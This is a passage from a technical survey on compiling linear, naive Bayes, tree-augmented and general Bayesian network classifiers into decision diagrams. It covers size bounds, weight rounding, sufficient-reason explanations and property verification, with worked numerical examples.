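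Their example is a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. It agrees on all eight inputs with the simpler rule A + B − C ≥ 1, for which W is 4. Starting from −1, the construction reaches six cells:

| Next feature | Running total | If the feature is 1 | If it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | total 0 | total −1 |
| B | 0 | total 1 | total 0 |
| B | −1 | total 0 | total −1 |
| C | 1 | yes | yes |
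| C | 0 | no | yes |
| C | −1 | no | no |

Two of the C cells give the same answer whether C is 0 or 1, so they need no test, and the finished OBDD has four test nodes. The neuron outputs 1 if A or B is 1 when C is 0, but only if both are 1 when C is 1. Setting only A to 1 or only B to 1 leads to the same C node because the total is 0 in both cases.

Multiplying the original weights by 100 instead gives 115, 95 and −105, with a threshold of 52, and raises W from 4 to 367. The four C cells now have totals of 158, 63, 43 and −52. The cells at 63 and 43 give the same output for each value of C, but the table stores them separately because their totals differ, so a later reduction step has to merge them. Chan and Darwiche's interval test would have merged them immediately. The final diagram is the same four-node OBDD. W is therefore only an upper limit, and it depends on how the weights are written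 as well as on the function.

### Rounding the weights of a digit classifier

Trained weights are rarely integers, so Shi and colleagues multiply them by a power of ten and drop the remaining fraction, which keeps a fixed number of digits. Each extra digit makes W about ten times larger, so the size limit, which is polynomial in W, is exponential in the number of digits.

The saving can still be enormous. For example, if 256 features have weights that average 1 in absolute value and are given to two decimal places, W is about 25,600 (ignoring the threshold) and the table has about 13 million cells. The bound for arbitrary weights is on the order of 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

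Shi and colleagues tested how much rounding the weights reduces accuracy. They trained a single neuron to tell 0 from 1 in the USPS dataset of handwritten digits, using all 256 pixels of each 16 × 16 black-and-white image. They then compiled it at increasing precision and averaged the results over ten random starting points for training. Test accuracy was around 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The OBDDs grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory. Results averaged over all 45 pairs of handwritten digits followed the same pattern.

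Accuracy can hide changed decisions, though. Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual images, and the compiled circuit is an exact account of the rounded classifier, which may differ slightly from the trained one. The admissions classifier shows what can go wrong. Rounding its weights and threshold to the nearest whole number gives

5W + 2F + E + 6G ≥ 9.

An applicant with work experience, a first application, an exam pass and poor grades now scores 8 and is rejected. In the original classifier, WFE is a sufficient reason for admission, but in a circuit compiled from the rounded weights it would not be. Rounding the weights to one decimal place instead keeps all sixteen decisions correct.

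Rounding 256 weights and a threshold to the nearest hundredth can shift the total relative to the threshold by at most 257 × 0.005, or about 1.29, so any image whose total is further than that from the threshold keeps its decision. A simpler solution is to deploy the rounded classifier itself, so that the explanations are exact for the model that makes the decisions. Its 98.6% accuracy seems high enough to justify this.

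### Weights that force a large diagram

Large weights do not always lead to large diagrams. If fifty features have weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2⁴⁹, W is over a quadrillion, but the feature values are the binary digits of the weighted sum. Comparing that sum with a threshold, starting from the most significant digit, needs at most one test node per digit, because the first digit that differs decides the result. More generally, Abío and colleagues prove that an OBDD of polynomial size exists if all weights are powers of two.

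Any integer is a sum of powers of two, so a feature with weight 3 can be split into two copies with weights 2 and 1. Abío and colleagues do this to translate constraints for SAT solvers, programs that search for an input satisfying a logical formula, and add clauses that force the copies to have the same value. The trick is less useful for explanation because the small diagram over the copies also accepts inputs in which copies of the same feature have different values. Its counts and sufficient reasons are therefore not those of the classifier.

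Diagrams become large when many partial instances over the same features have different totals and each can still be completed to reach the threshold exactly. A completion that brings the higher of two such totals exactly to the threshold leaves the lower one short, so the two partial instances need separate nodes.

*On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* (Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, 1994) uses this argument to show that the bound with n/2 in the exponent is tight for a fixed order. Its example uses the weights 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n/2−1), each twice, with the threshold at half their total. If the order places one full set of weights before the other, every setting of the first half has a different total. Each total reaches the threshold exactly when every feature in the second half takes the opposite value of the feature with the same weight in the first.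 The diagram therefore has 2^(n/2) nodes in the middle, one for each setting of the first half. If features with equal weights are adjacent in the order, however, the number of nodes per level stays constant.

Good orders are hard to find in general. Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima, in *Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions*, report that sorting the features by weight does not guarantee one. Reversing an order makes almost no difference, changing the diagram's size by at most n − 1 nodes, according to Takenaga, Kaneda and Yajima's *Variable Ordering and the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*. This explains why strongest-first and weakest-first orders gave almost equal averages in Chan and Darwiche's experiments.

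To rule out every order, Hosaka and colleagues arrange k² features in a square grid. The feature in row i and column j has the weight

$$w_{i,j} = 2^{\,i-1} + 2^{\,j+k-1},$$

a binary number with one digit for its row and one for its column. The threshold is again half of the total. Whatever the order, at some point it has reached half of the rows or half of the columns. By then at least 2^(k/2) different totals are possible, and each can still finish exactly on the threshold. With n = k² features, every OBDD therefore has at least 2^(√n/2) nodes. This holds without any assumption about P and NP. Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima later raised the bound to the order of n·2^(c·n^(1−ε)).

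Diagrams can be large even when no combination of weights adds up exactly to the threshold. Assuming NP differs from co-NP, Abío and colleagues show that some constraints of this kind have no polynomial-size OBDD in any variable order. They expect such cases to be rare in practice, because the threshold in industrial problems usually grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

Switching to SDDs or d-DNNFs does not avoid this exponential growth, although they can be much smaller than OBDDs for some functions. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (de Colnet, 2021) uses the same grid of weights with the threshold 2^(2k) − 1 and proves that every DNNF for this single constraint has size 2^Ω(k), which is exponential in the square root of the number of features. DNNFs are d-DNNFs without the restriction on or-gates, so the bound also applies to OBDDs, SDDs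 and d-DNNFs.

The proof counts rectangles, where a rectangle is a condition on one block of features joined by "and" to a condition on the remaining features, with at least a third of the features in each block. A DNNF with s gates yields at most s rectangles that together cover all accepted instances. These instances include the k! grids with exactly one positive feature in each row and each column, because every binary digit of such a grid's total is 1, which makes the total equal to the threshold. If a rectangle contains two such grids, it also contains the two mixtures that take one block from each grid. Both mixtures must reach the threshold, and their totals add up to twice the threshold, so each total must equal it exactly. The binary digits of these totals then imply that both mixtures also have exactly one positive feature in each row and column. Few grids can be mixed this way,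 so each rectangle covers only a tiny fraction of the k! grids, and the number of rectangles must be exponential.

These theorems describe how circuit size grows, and they guarantee little at realistic sizes. For 256 features, Hosaka and colleagues' lower bound is only 256 nodes, and the closed formula at the end of de Colnet's proof gives about 14 gates. Their weights at that size also reach ten digits, far more precision than the digit classifier needed. The theorems do rule out a compiler with a polynomial size guarantee for all linear classifiers, whichever of these circuits it produces. This limit also applies to newer tools such as the one in *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* (2025), which works on threshold constraints directly.

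### Explaining a linear classifier without compiling it

Building a circuit to find a linear classifier's sufficient reasons may be a waste of effort, because one can read them almost directly off the weights. Marques-Silva and colleagues calculate how far the total would fall if each feature in turn took its worst value instead of its actual one. For the applicant with all four features, the drops are 5.57 for good grades, 5.38 for work experience, 2.23 for a first application and 1.33 for the exam. They add up to 14.51, but her total is only 5.83 above the threshold. The drops for the features kept in a sufficient reason must therefore add up to more than 14.51 − 5.83 = 8.68.

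Taking the largest drops first gives G and W, which total 10.95, so WG is her shortest sufficient reason. This greedy choice is always optimal, because no other set of the same size has a larger sum. Sorting the drops takes most of the time, so the method runs in time proportional to n log n. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard on a general OBDD, but the greedy method can use a linear classifier's weights, which the OBDD does not keep.

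To list all the reasons, Marques-Silva and colleagues go through the sorted features and try both keeping and leaving out each one. They stop as soon as the kept features' drops add up to more than the required amount, and abandon a branch when the remaining features can't make up the shortfall. Keeping G and leaving out W gives FEG, with a total of 9.13. Leaving out G gives WFE, with 8.94. Without G and W, the remaining drops total only 3.56, so the search ends with her three reasons. No reason contains a superfluous feature, because the last feature kept has the smallest drop and was still necessary, and removing any other would leave a larger gap. The time between one reason and the next is at most proportional to n log n.

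On 37 datasets with 94,174 instances to explain, the direct method took at most 12 seconds to list up to a million reasons for one instance, and 0.23 seconds on average. On the nine classifiers that the Darwiche group's compiler could handle, listing reasons from the finished circuit was 4 to 20 times slower than the direct method, even without counting compilation time. The direct method also accepts real-valued features with known limits, which compilation can handle only after dividing them into ranges.

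This objection seems decisive for computing sufficient reasons of a single linear classifier, because the direct method is faster, covers more models and has a better guarantee.

Compilation is still useful for questions about all instances at once, such as how many the classifier accepts. The NP-hardness proof relies on this count, so a fast way to compute it from the weights would also solve number partitioning.

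It is also hard to tell from the weights alone whether two classifiers compute the same function. In an example from Abío and colleagues, 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ ≤ 6 is the same function as 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ ≤ 5, because no subset of 2, 3 and 5 adds up to 6. Raising the limit to 7 does change the function, since 2 + 5 = 7. Deciding whether such a change matters means deciding whether some subset of the weights has a given sum, which is another NP-complete problem. Two OBDDs with the same variable order can be compared quickly.

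A feature's weight doesn't always show whether the feature matters. In 2A + 2B + C ≥ 2, C has a positive weight but never affects the answer, because A or B alone is enough and C alone is not. Shi and colleagues note that detecting an unused input of a neuron is NP-hard given its weights but takes linear time on a tractable circuit. If C were a protected feature, this test would show whether the classifier ever makes a decision biased on it.

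The direct method also requires each feature to add its own amount to the total. It does not apply when one feature's effect depends on another's value, or when one neuron's output is another's input.

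## Latent trees and tree-augmented naive Bayes: features that depend on one another

Two tests for the same infection give overlapping information. Once one comes back positive, the other probably will too, so it adds little. Naive Bayes ignores such overlaps, which makes it easier to compile. Shih (2019) points out in *Explaining Classifiers* that one can divide the features of a naive Bayes classifier into read and unread ones in any way, but that this freedom disappears when features interact.

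### Why a half-read subtree needs more than one number

A Bayesian network is a probabilistic model drawn as a graph, in which each variable depends directly on the variables whose arrows point to it. In a latent-tree classifier, the graph is a tree with the class at the root, the features at the leaves, and possibly latent (unobserved) variables in between. Naive Bayes is the special case with no latent variables.

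In an invented example, half of all patients have a disease, and a classifier outputs yes if the probability of disease is at least 0.60. The class has two children, a symptom and a latent variable called inflammation. The symptom is present in 74% of ill patients and 26% of healthy ones, and inflammation is present in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Inflammation has two children of its own, blood tests A and B. Each test is positive for 90% of patients with inflammation and 10% of those without.

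A positive result on A alone multiplies the odds of disease by 0.74/0.26, or 2.85. Naive Bayes would multiply by 2.85 again for a positive B, which makes 8.10. In the tree, two positive results together multiply the odds by only

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9^2 + 0.2 \times 0.1^2}{0.2 \times 0.9^2 + 0.8 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.65}{0.17} = 3.82.$$

Now compare two patients who have had test A but not yet test B:

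| Symptom | Test A | Probability of disease | If B is positive | If B is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | negative | 0.50 | 0.74 yes | 0.43 no |
| no | positive | 0.50 | 0.57 no | 0.26 no |

Both patients have log-odds of exactly 0, so a naive Bayes compiler would merge them, but a positive B leads to different decisions. The probability of inflammation is 0.17 for the first patient and 0.83 for the second, which makes a positive B much more informative for the first.

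Once both test results are known, this difference no longer matters. Two positive results add 1.34 to the log-odds of disease, two negative results subtract 1.34, and one of each adds nothing. The branches below the class are independent given the class, so the tests can affect the rest of the tree only through this amount. The compiler again needs only the running total and can merge by equivalence interval, as in naive Bayes.

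### Finishing the smallest subtree first

Shih and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm. It starts at the class and repeats two steps until it has read every feature:

- If the current variable has only one unprocessed child, and that child is a latent variable, move down to it.
- Otherwise, take the unprocessed child with the fewest features below it. Add those features to the diagram one at a time, merging equivalent classifiers after each, then mark the child as processed.

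Suppose one latent variable below the class has two features, while another has two latent children with three features each. The algorithm first reads the two features. Only the larger branch remains, so the algorithm moves down into it and reads one group of three. It then moves down again and reads the last three features one by one.

For the disease classifier, the order is the symptom, then A and B. The finished diagram has three test nodes and outputs yes if the patient has the symptom and at least one positive test.

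After moving down, with the symptom already read, the compiler only has to track how strong the evidence for inflammation must be. For a patient with the symptom, the test results must be at least 0.32 times as probable with inflammation as without it. One positive and one negative result give a ratio of 1, which is enough, while two negative results give about 0.01, which is not. For a patient without the symptom, no combination of test results is enough, because even certain inflammation would bring the probability of disease to only 0.58.

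### The bound

Shih and colleagues prove that the diagram for n features with at most b values each has size O(b^(3n/4)), and that the algorithm takes O(n·b^(3n/4)) time. When the algorithm has read i features and just finished a subtree, there are at most bⁱ partial instances and roughly bⁿ⁻ⁱ different ways the remaining decisions can turn out, so merging leaves at most about min(bⁱ, bⁿ⁻ⁱ) open branches.

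The next subtree is the smallest of at least two, so it contains at most half of the n − i unread features. Even if no branches merge while the algorithm reads it, their number grows by a factor of at most b^((n−i)/2). The number of open branches therefore never exceeds

$$\min\{\, b^{(n+i)/2},\; b^{3(n-i)/2} \,\}.$$

The first term grows with i and the second shrinks. Both equal b^(3n/4) at i = n/2. Adding up the levels does not change the order of magnitude.

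The estimate of bⁿ⁻ⁱ remainders relies on ranking them by a single number. After a move down to a latent variable, this ranking is possible if the variable has two values, as inflammation does. With three values, the earlier features can shift the decision in two independent directions, so the proof would need a further argument.

If the class has k children with about n/k features each, according to Shih and colleagues, the size bound falls to O(b^(n/2)), the same as for naive Bayes. Ignoring constant factors, the two bounds for yes/no features are:

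| Features | Instances | General latent tree | Evenly divided tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 32,768 | 1,024 |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1,048,576 |

The lower bound comes without a separate proof, and the counting argument supports it only if the subtrees are small. With forty features in twenty pairs, reading a pair multiplies the number of branches by at most four. With four subtrees of ten features each, there can be 2²⁰ branches after the second subtree, and the third can multiply them by 2¹⁰ to give 2³⁰, which is no better than the general bound.

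Shih and colleagues report no separate measurements for latent trees. Their detailed case study, the votes classifier, is naive Bayes. They also timed the listing of sufficient reasons on three other datasets, but don't state which network structures they used:

| Dataset | Features | Seconds per instance | Nodes in the diagram of one instance's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| spect | 22 | 0.02 | 437 |
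| msnbc | 16 | 0.02 | 446 |
| nltcs | 15 | 0.02 | 111 |

These are averages over 50 instances. They measure work on a finished diagram, not the size of a compiled latent tree or the time taken to compile it.

### Tree-augmented naive Bayes

In a tree-augmented naive Bayes classifier (TAN), each feature depends on the class and at most one other feature, and there are no latent variables. In an admissions classifier, for example, the chance of passing the exam could depend on the applicant's grades as well as the class.

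Suppose that passing adds 0.3 to the log-odds of an applicant with good grades and 1.5 to those of an applicant with poor grades, while failing subtracts 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. With E for the exam and G for good grades, the exam's contribution is

−0.3 + 0.1G + 1.8E − 1.3EG.

The last term is a correction that applies only when both are positive. Chubarian and Turán use this form for the whole classifier, which answers yes when

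$$\gamma + \sum_i \alpha_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j \ge 0,$$

with one product for each pair of directly linked features. This representation is exact. Naive Bayes is the case without products, and a network in which features have more parents needs products of more than two features.

The exact OBDD for a tree-augmented naive Bayes classifier extends the running-total table for linear classifiers. Besides the total, each node records the values of features already read that still have an unread neighbour. If the features form a chain and are read from one end to the other, each node records at most one such value. More generally, the links between features form one or more trees, and some reading order needs at most 1.26 · log₂ n recorded values for n features. For forty features, that is at most six values, or 64 combinations.

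The direct links therefore add little complexity. The number of possible totals can still be exponential, since the coefficients can need many digits. Naive Bayes is a special case of TAN, so the lower bounds for linear classifiers also imply that some TANs have no exact OBDD of polynomial size.

The exact diagram can still be smaller than the full table. Chubarian and Turán prove that, among nodes with the same recorded values, any completion accepted from one node is also accepted from every node with a higher total, as in naive Bayes. After ℓ of the n features have been read, with six values recorded, merging therefore leaves at most 64 · (2ⁿ⁻ˡ + 1) nodes. There are also at most 2ˡ partial instances. For forty features, the two limits meet at ℓ = 23, so the widest level has at most about 8 million nodes, compared with about a million for naive Bayes.

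TANs are easier than latent trees in this respect because the parent of a feature is itself a feature, so the compiler can record its value in one bit. For a half-read latent subtree, the compiler would instead have to record a probability for the latent variable, and that probability can differ for every partial instance.

### A small diagram with occasional errors

Chubarian and Turán's polynomial-size approximation for naive Bayes is a special case of their theorem for TANs with yes/no features. The construction works upwards from the last level of the exact diagram, without writing out the whole diagram. It groups the nodes on a level by their recorded values and sorts each group by total, so the probability that a random completion leads to a yes rises along the group.

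The algorithm uses binary search to choose which of these nodes to keep, spacing them so that the probability grows by a factor of about 1 + δ from one to the next. It redirects each branch that led to a discarded node to the next kept node with a higher total. These small increases multiply from level to level, so δ must be on the order of ε/n to keep the overall error below ε.

A polynomial-size diagram is not always smaller than the exact one. With forty features and an error of 1%, δ is about 0.00025. If the inputs were independent fair coin flips, a single group halfway through the diagram could keep about 55,000 nodes, and there can be up to 64 groups. The size guarantee is then hardly better than the one for the exact diagram, so the approximation is probably worthwhile only with many more features. Chubarian and Turán prove the result but do not test an implementation.

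Because every redirection goes to a higher total, the approximate diagram may accept an instance that the classifier rejects, but it never rejects one that the classifier accepts. Therefore, if a set of feature values guarantees a no in the approximate diagram, it also guarantees a no from the classifier, although a smaller set might be enough. The same does not hold for a yes, so to get reliable reasons for acceptance, one could approximate the opposite class instead.

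The error rate also depends on which instances are common. Chubarian and Turán measure it on the input distribution that the TAN implies, which they first have to approximate because it mixes the distributions of two classes. An error rate of 1% means that one randomly drawn applicant in a hundred may get the wrong decision, and these errors could include every applicant of some rare kind. People with unusual cases are perhaps the most likely to ask for an explanation.

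*Approximating bounded tree-width Bayesian network classifiers with OBDD* (2020) extends the result from TANs to networks of bounded tree-width, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. For any fixed tree-width, the approximation still takes polynomial time.

### Verifying a property of a network

The medical and educational case studies in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* use exact diagrams. To test whether a classifier is monotone in a feature, one makes two copies of its diagram, fixes the feature to negative in the first and positive in the second, and looks for an instance that the first accepts and the second rejects. Any such instance is a counterexample to monotonicity.

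*Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2012) shows why such a check can be worth making. It tested a network for staging oesophageal cancer, developed with gastroenterologists from the Netherlands Cancer Institute. On the records of 156 patients, the network was about 85% accurate, but it got the stage wrong for one group. The study checked whether the predicted stage moves consistently in one direction as an observed value increases. It did this without compiling the network, using a simplified version that records only the direction in which each variable influences another.

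The check confirmed monotonicity for 19 of the 21 observable variables and was inconclusive for the other two. Closer examination showed that monotonicity did not hold for those two, which explained the errors in the group that the network had been staging wrongly. If the network could be compiled, an exact diagram would have settled both variables without further investigation.

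## Bayesian networks of any structure: compiling a yes/no class block by block

In many Bayesian networks, a symptom has several possible causes and each cause has several symptoms, so the graph is not a tree. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) presented the first compiler for networks of any structure. The class must be a yes/no variable without parents, and the features yes/no variables without children. The compiler produces an OBDD.

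### Splitting the features at one variable

A variable d-separates two groups of variables if the network's arrows alone guarantee that the groups are independent given that variable's value. The compiler looks for an unobserved variable H that d-separates some of the features from the class and all the other features. It reads those other features first. Their values then affect the probabilities of the remaining features only through the probabilities of H's values.

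Zhang and Darwiche illustrate this with a small network with class A, features D, E and F, and unobserved variables B and C. D depends on B alone, while E and F each depend on both B and C. B therefore separates D from everything else, but no single variable does the same for E or F. The only way to divide the features is into two blocks, with {E, F} read first and {D} second.

This sequence of groups is called a block ordering. At every boundary between blocks, a single yes/no variable must separate the later blocks from both the class and the earlier blocks.

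When the compiler has fixed the features before a boundary, it constructs a sub-classifier, a smaller network that makes the same decisions on the remaining features:

1. Cut H off from its parents and make it a child of the class.
2. Set the probabilities of the class, and of H given the class, to their values given the observed features.
3. Delete everything that is no longer needed to predict the later features.

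Shih proves in his thesis that the sub-classifier gives every completion the same class probability as the full network, and therefore the same decision.

To put numbers on the small network, suppose that A has a prior probability of 0.50 and the threshold is also 0.50. If A is positive, B is positive with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.7. If A is negative, these fall to 0.2 and 0.3. D is positive with probability 0.5 when B is positive and 0.2 when it is not. The other two features have these probabilities:

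| B | C | Probability of E | Probability of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| no | no | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If E and F are both positive, the probability of A falls to 0.40. B now has probability 0.73 if A is positive and 0.15 if A is negative. The sub-classifier is the chain from A to B to D with these probabilities, and it no longer includes C.

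### What the compiler keeps at a boundary

Let u be the values read so far and v a completion, meaning a set of values for the remaining features. Because H separates the two, the classifier says yes exactly when

$$\sum_h a_h \Pr(v \mid h) \ge 0, \quad \text{where } a_h = \Pr(c, h \mid u) - T\,\Pr(h \mid u).$$

Each a_h measures how far the case for a yes is above or below the threshold when H has the value h. If neither of the two numbers is negative, every completion gets a yes. If both are negative, every completion gets a no. Otherwise they have opposite signs and only their ratio matters, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change any decision.

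In the example, the number for a positive B is always above zero and the number for a negative B always below. A completion v gets a yes if

$$\frac{a_B}{-a_{\neg B}} \ge \frac{\Pr(v \mid \neg B)}{\Pr(v \mid B)}.$$

The right-hand side is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a positive D and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a negative one. The four settings of the first block give:

| E | F | Probability of A so far | a for B | a for ¬B | Ratio | Decision |
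|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.40 | 0.102 | −0.200 | 0.51 | yes if D is positive |
| yes | no | 0.27 | 0.041 | −0.268 | 0.15 | no |
| no | yes | 0.75 | 0.282 | −0.037 | 7.67 | yes |
| no | no | 0.58 | 0.161 | −0.084 | 1.91 | yes |

The last two settings give A different probabilities, but they share a sub-diagram because both ratios are at least 1.6. This is Chan and Darwiche's equivalence interval, applied to a ratio instead of the running total of evidence. The compiler searches its cache for a match as it does for naive Bayes, but two sub-classifiers must also have the same pattern of signs to match.

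No such test is available inside a block. After reading E alone, the compiler still has F and D to read, and F depends on both B and C. It would have to keep one number for each of the four combinations of B and C, and no single ratio would rank the completions. Two partial instances could each accept a completion that the other rejects. Shih's algorithm therefore writes out each block as a full decision tree and looks for matches only at the end of the block.

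A final step reduces the whole diagram by merging identical nodes and removing unnecessary tests, both within and between blocks. In the example, the tree tests F after a negative E, but both results lead to yes, so the reduction removes that test. The final diagram has three nodes and outputs yes if E is negative, or if E, F and D are all positive. The reduction makes the diagram smaller but doesn't shorten the time needed to build the full tree.

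### The guarantees

The bounds depend on how many features each block contains and where the block comes in the order. With pᵢ features in block i of m, the width of a block ordering is

$$w = \max_i \left[\, p_i + \min\{\, p_1 + \dots + p_{i-1},\; p_i + \dots + p_m \,\} \right].$$

(The thesis prints a product in place of the first plus sign, but the counting argument behind the bound gives a sum, and nearly all the widths in its tables agree with that.)

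As in naive Bayes, the number of nodes at the start of a block has two limits. One comes from the settings of the earlier features and the other from the completions, but here the second limit is twice as large because there are two possible patterns of signs. The block then multiplies the number of nodes by at most 2^pᵢ.

Shih proves that the OBDD has O(2ʷ) nodes. Compilation takes O(S·R + w·2ʷ) time, where R is the time for one probability calculation on the network and S is the total number of settings across all blocks. S is often far smaller than the number of sub-classifiers. The separating variable at the previous boundary makes the current block conditionally independent of everything before it, so the compiler can do one set of probability calculations per setting of the block and reuse the results for every earlier partial instance.

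For networks that divide into many small blocks, the bound is about as good as for naive Bayes. Shih's example is a ladder-shaped network of width about n/2, with two features in each block except the last, which has three. He gives the same width for a network of k equal clusters around one central variable. But by the definition above, the width is n/2 + n/k when k is even, which is close to n/2 only when k is large. With two clusters the width is n, so the guarantee is no better than for a full decision tree.

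Shih chooses the blocks greedily. The method picks the separating variable that leaves the fewest features in the first block, then repeats this on the sub-classifier. This takes O(n⁴) time, which is small compared with the compilation itself, but it does not always find the ordering with the smallest width.

### When no useful split exists

If D also depended on C, no single variable would separate any feature from the others, so all three would have to go into one block. In general, a network without a split has width n, and the compiler performs inference for each of the 2ⁿ instances before it can shrink the diagram.

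Two of the classifiers that Shih tested come close to this. Both come from win95pts, a network for finding out why a print job failed, and have 15 of their 16 features in one block. The compiler still finished each in 21 seconds, because 15 yes/no features have only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. The resulting diagrams have just 498 and 291 nodes, so the functions were simple, but the compiler could hardly use that simplicity during the search because nearly all the features were in one block.

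Compilation takes much longer on larger networks. The compilation time divided by the number of settings of the largest block is roughly 0.6 milliseconds for these two classifiers and about 50 milliseconds for Andes, a network that models students' skills in solving physics problems. Andes has 223 variables, compared with 76 for win95pts, and its jointree width, which determines how long inference takes, is 18 instead of 9. At these rates, a single block of thirty features would take about eight days on win95pts and a year and a half or more on Andes.

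### Sizes and times on existing networks

For each of three networks, Shih tried several root variables as the class, with all the leaves as features and a threshold of one half. Two other networks, tcc4e and emdec6g, were too large to compile with all their leaves, so he used only a sample of the leaves.

| Network | Features | Largest block | OBDD nodes | Compilation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
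| win95pts, 7 classes | 16 | 13 to 15 | 31 to 890 | 5 to 21 seconds |
| cpcs54, 3 classes | 13 | 11 or 12 | 13 to 92 | 35 to 69 seconds |
| Andes, 4 classes | 24 | 18 or 19 | 47 to 5,454 | 3.3 to 7.6 hours |
| tcc4e | 21 | 11 | 167 | 4 seconds |
| tcc4e | 30 | 20 | 3,057 | 31 minutes |
| tcc4e | 38 | 26 | 22,508 | 25 hours |
| emdec6g | 27 | 10 | 122 | 11 seconds |
| emdec6g | 30 | 21 | 4,154 | 41 minutes |
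| emdec6g | 33 | 22 | 3,855 | 88 minutes |

The diagrams are all small. The largest has 22,508 nodes and covers about 275 billion instances. The main constraint is compilation time, which tracks the size of the largest block much more closely than the number of features. On win95pts, blocks of 13, 14 and 15 features took about 5, 11 and 21 seconds, roughly doubling with each added feature. On emdec6g, going from 27 to 30 features raised the time more than 200-fold because the largest block grew from 10 features to 21. Adding three more features enlarged that block by only one and roughly doubled the time.

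The mismatch between compile time and diagram size was greatest for an Andes classifier that took over three hours to compile into a diagram of 47 nodes. Most of that time was probably avoidable, since Zhang and Darwiche's later compiler took 12 seconds for the same class.

According to Shih, a threshold that puts nearly all instances in one class can lead to a very small diagram and a short compilation, while one that splits them evenly generally gives a larger diagram. Using a threshold of one half for every class may therefore make some of these classifiers seem easier to compile than they would be in practice.

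### A printer fault and a physics student

One win95pts classifier predicts whether the printer is offline. Shih took an instance that the classifier labels offline, in which seven of the sixteen features are positive. Its only minimum-cardinality explanation keeps a single positive feature, the greyed-out printer icon. The other six positive features could all have been negative without changing the diagnosis.

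The shortest sufficient reason contains three observations: the icon is greyed out, the problem is repeatable and the graphics are not distorted. These guarantee the diagnosis for all 8,192 settings of the other thirteen features.

In the Andes example, the class is whether a student has learned to try kinematics, the equations of motion, on a problem. Shih first verified that the classifier is monotone, a sensible requirement for any assessment. He also describes unateness, a looser property that allows some features to count consistently against a yes. With an OBDD, checking unateness is just as practical as checking monotonicity.

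He then took a student who had five positive features and was assessed positively. Three of these features, trying kinematics for acceleration, duration and displacement, are enough for the positive assessment. Because the classifier is monotone, they also form a shortest sufficient reason.

The assessment is still fragile, because changing one feature from positive to negative is enough to reverse it. That feature must be one of the three, since no change outside a sufficient reason can affect the decision. Shih calls the smallest number of changes that reverses a decision its robustness, which here is 1. On an OBDD, robustness can be computed in linear time by working up from the sinks. A sink with the opposite decision has value 0, and a sink with the same decision has value infinity. The value at each other node is the smaller of the value at the child that the instance leads to and one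 more than the value at the other child. The shortest contrastive explanation is therefore easy to find on an OBDD, even though finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard.

A network such as Andes has dozens of roots that could serve as the class, and many leaves may have no influence on a given root. In a reduced OBDD, a feature can affect the classification if and only if some node tests it, so one pass over the diagram finds the features that don't need to be observed.

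### Limits of the design

Requiring a single separating variable rules out many natural divisions. In the small network, B and C together separate E and F from A and D, so D could go first if the compiler accepted pairs. The construction of sub-classifiers would still work if the pair were treated as one variable with four values, because Shih's proof of it holds for any number of values. But the equivalence test would not work, because four values give four numbers a_h and three independent ratios, so there is no longer an interval to search. A single separating variable with three values has the same problem.

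A linear order of blocks also leaves some of the network's structure unused. Suppose two large groups of features hang from the class on separate branches. The compiler has to finish one group before starting the other, and it can't merge partial instances halfway through the first. At that point, the rest of the first group depends on the features already read and the whole second group depends on the class, so no single variable separates all the remaining features from those already read. The compiler therefore writes out the first group as one full tree, even if that group would divide into small blocks on its own. Only the last group in the order benefits from its internal structure.

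The definition of a_h depends on the class being yes/no, because it compares the probability of one class with a fixed threshold. A classifier for three diseases normally picks the most probable one. It would pick a disease with probability 0.40 if the other two had 0.35 and 0.25, but not if they had 0.45 and 0.15. Compiling a separate yes/no classifier for each disease would not reproduce these decisions, because a fixed threshold gives the same answer for 0.40 in both cases.

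## Bayesian networks with several classes: compiling along a feature tree

In March 2026, Zhang and Darwiche published a compiler for Bayesian network classifiers with any number of classes. It finds the most probable class by comparing one class with each of its rivals instead of with a fixed threshold. Features may have more than two values. As before, the class must have no parents and the features must have no children.

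The 2019 compiler by Shih and colleagues processes features in blocks and needs a single yes/no variable to separate the later blocks from the rest. Zhang and Darwiche allow several variables to do this, each with any number of values. But they replace the ratio test, which detects equivalent partial instances, with a test that detects only partial instances whose outcome is already certain.

### From jointree to feature tree

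A jointree is a tree used to compute probabilities in a Bayesian network. Its nodes are sets of variables called clusters. Each variable must appear together with all its parents in at least one cluster, and a variable that appears in two clusters must appear in every cluster on the path between them. The variables shared by two neighbouring clusters form the separator of the edge between them. Given the separator's values, the variables found only on one side of the edge are independent of those found only on the other.

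The small network from the previous section has class A, unobserved variables B and C, and features D, E and F. One jointree for it is:

- {A, B, C}
  - {B, D}
  - {B, C}
    - {B, C, E}
    - {B, C, F}

The edge between {A, B, C} and {B, C} has the separator {B, C}, the pair that the 2019 compiler could not use.

A feature tree is a connected part of the jointree that contains the class and every feature. The jointree above is already a feature tree. In a larger network, the feature tree can leave out clusters needed only to compute the initial probabilities. Zhang and Darwiche also rearrange the tree so that features appear only in its end clusters and no cluster has more than two children. Neither change increases the width.

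### Deciding a case before reading every feature

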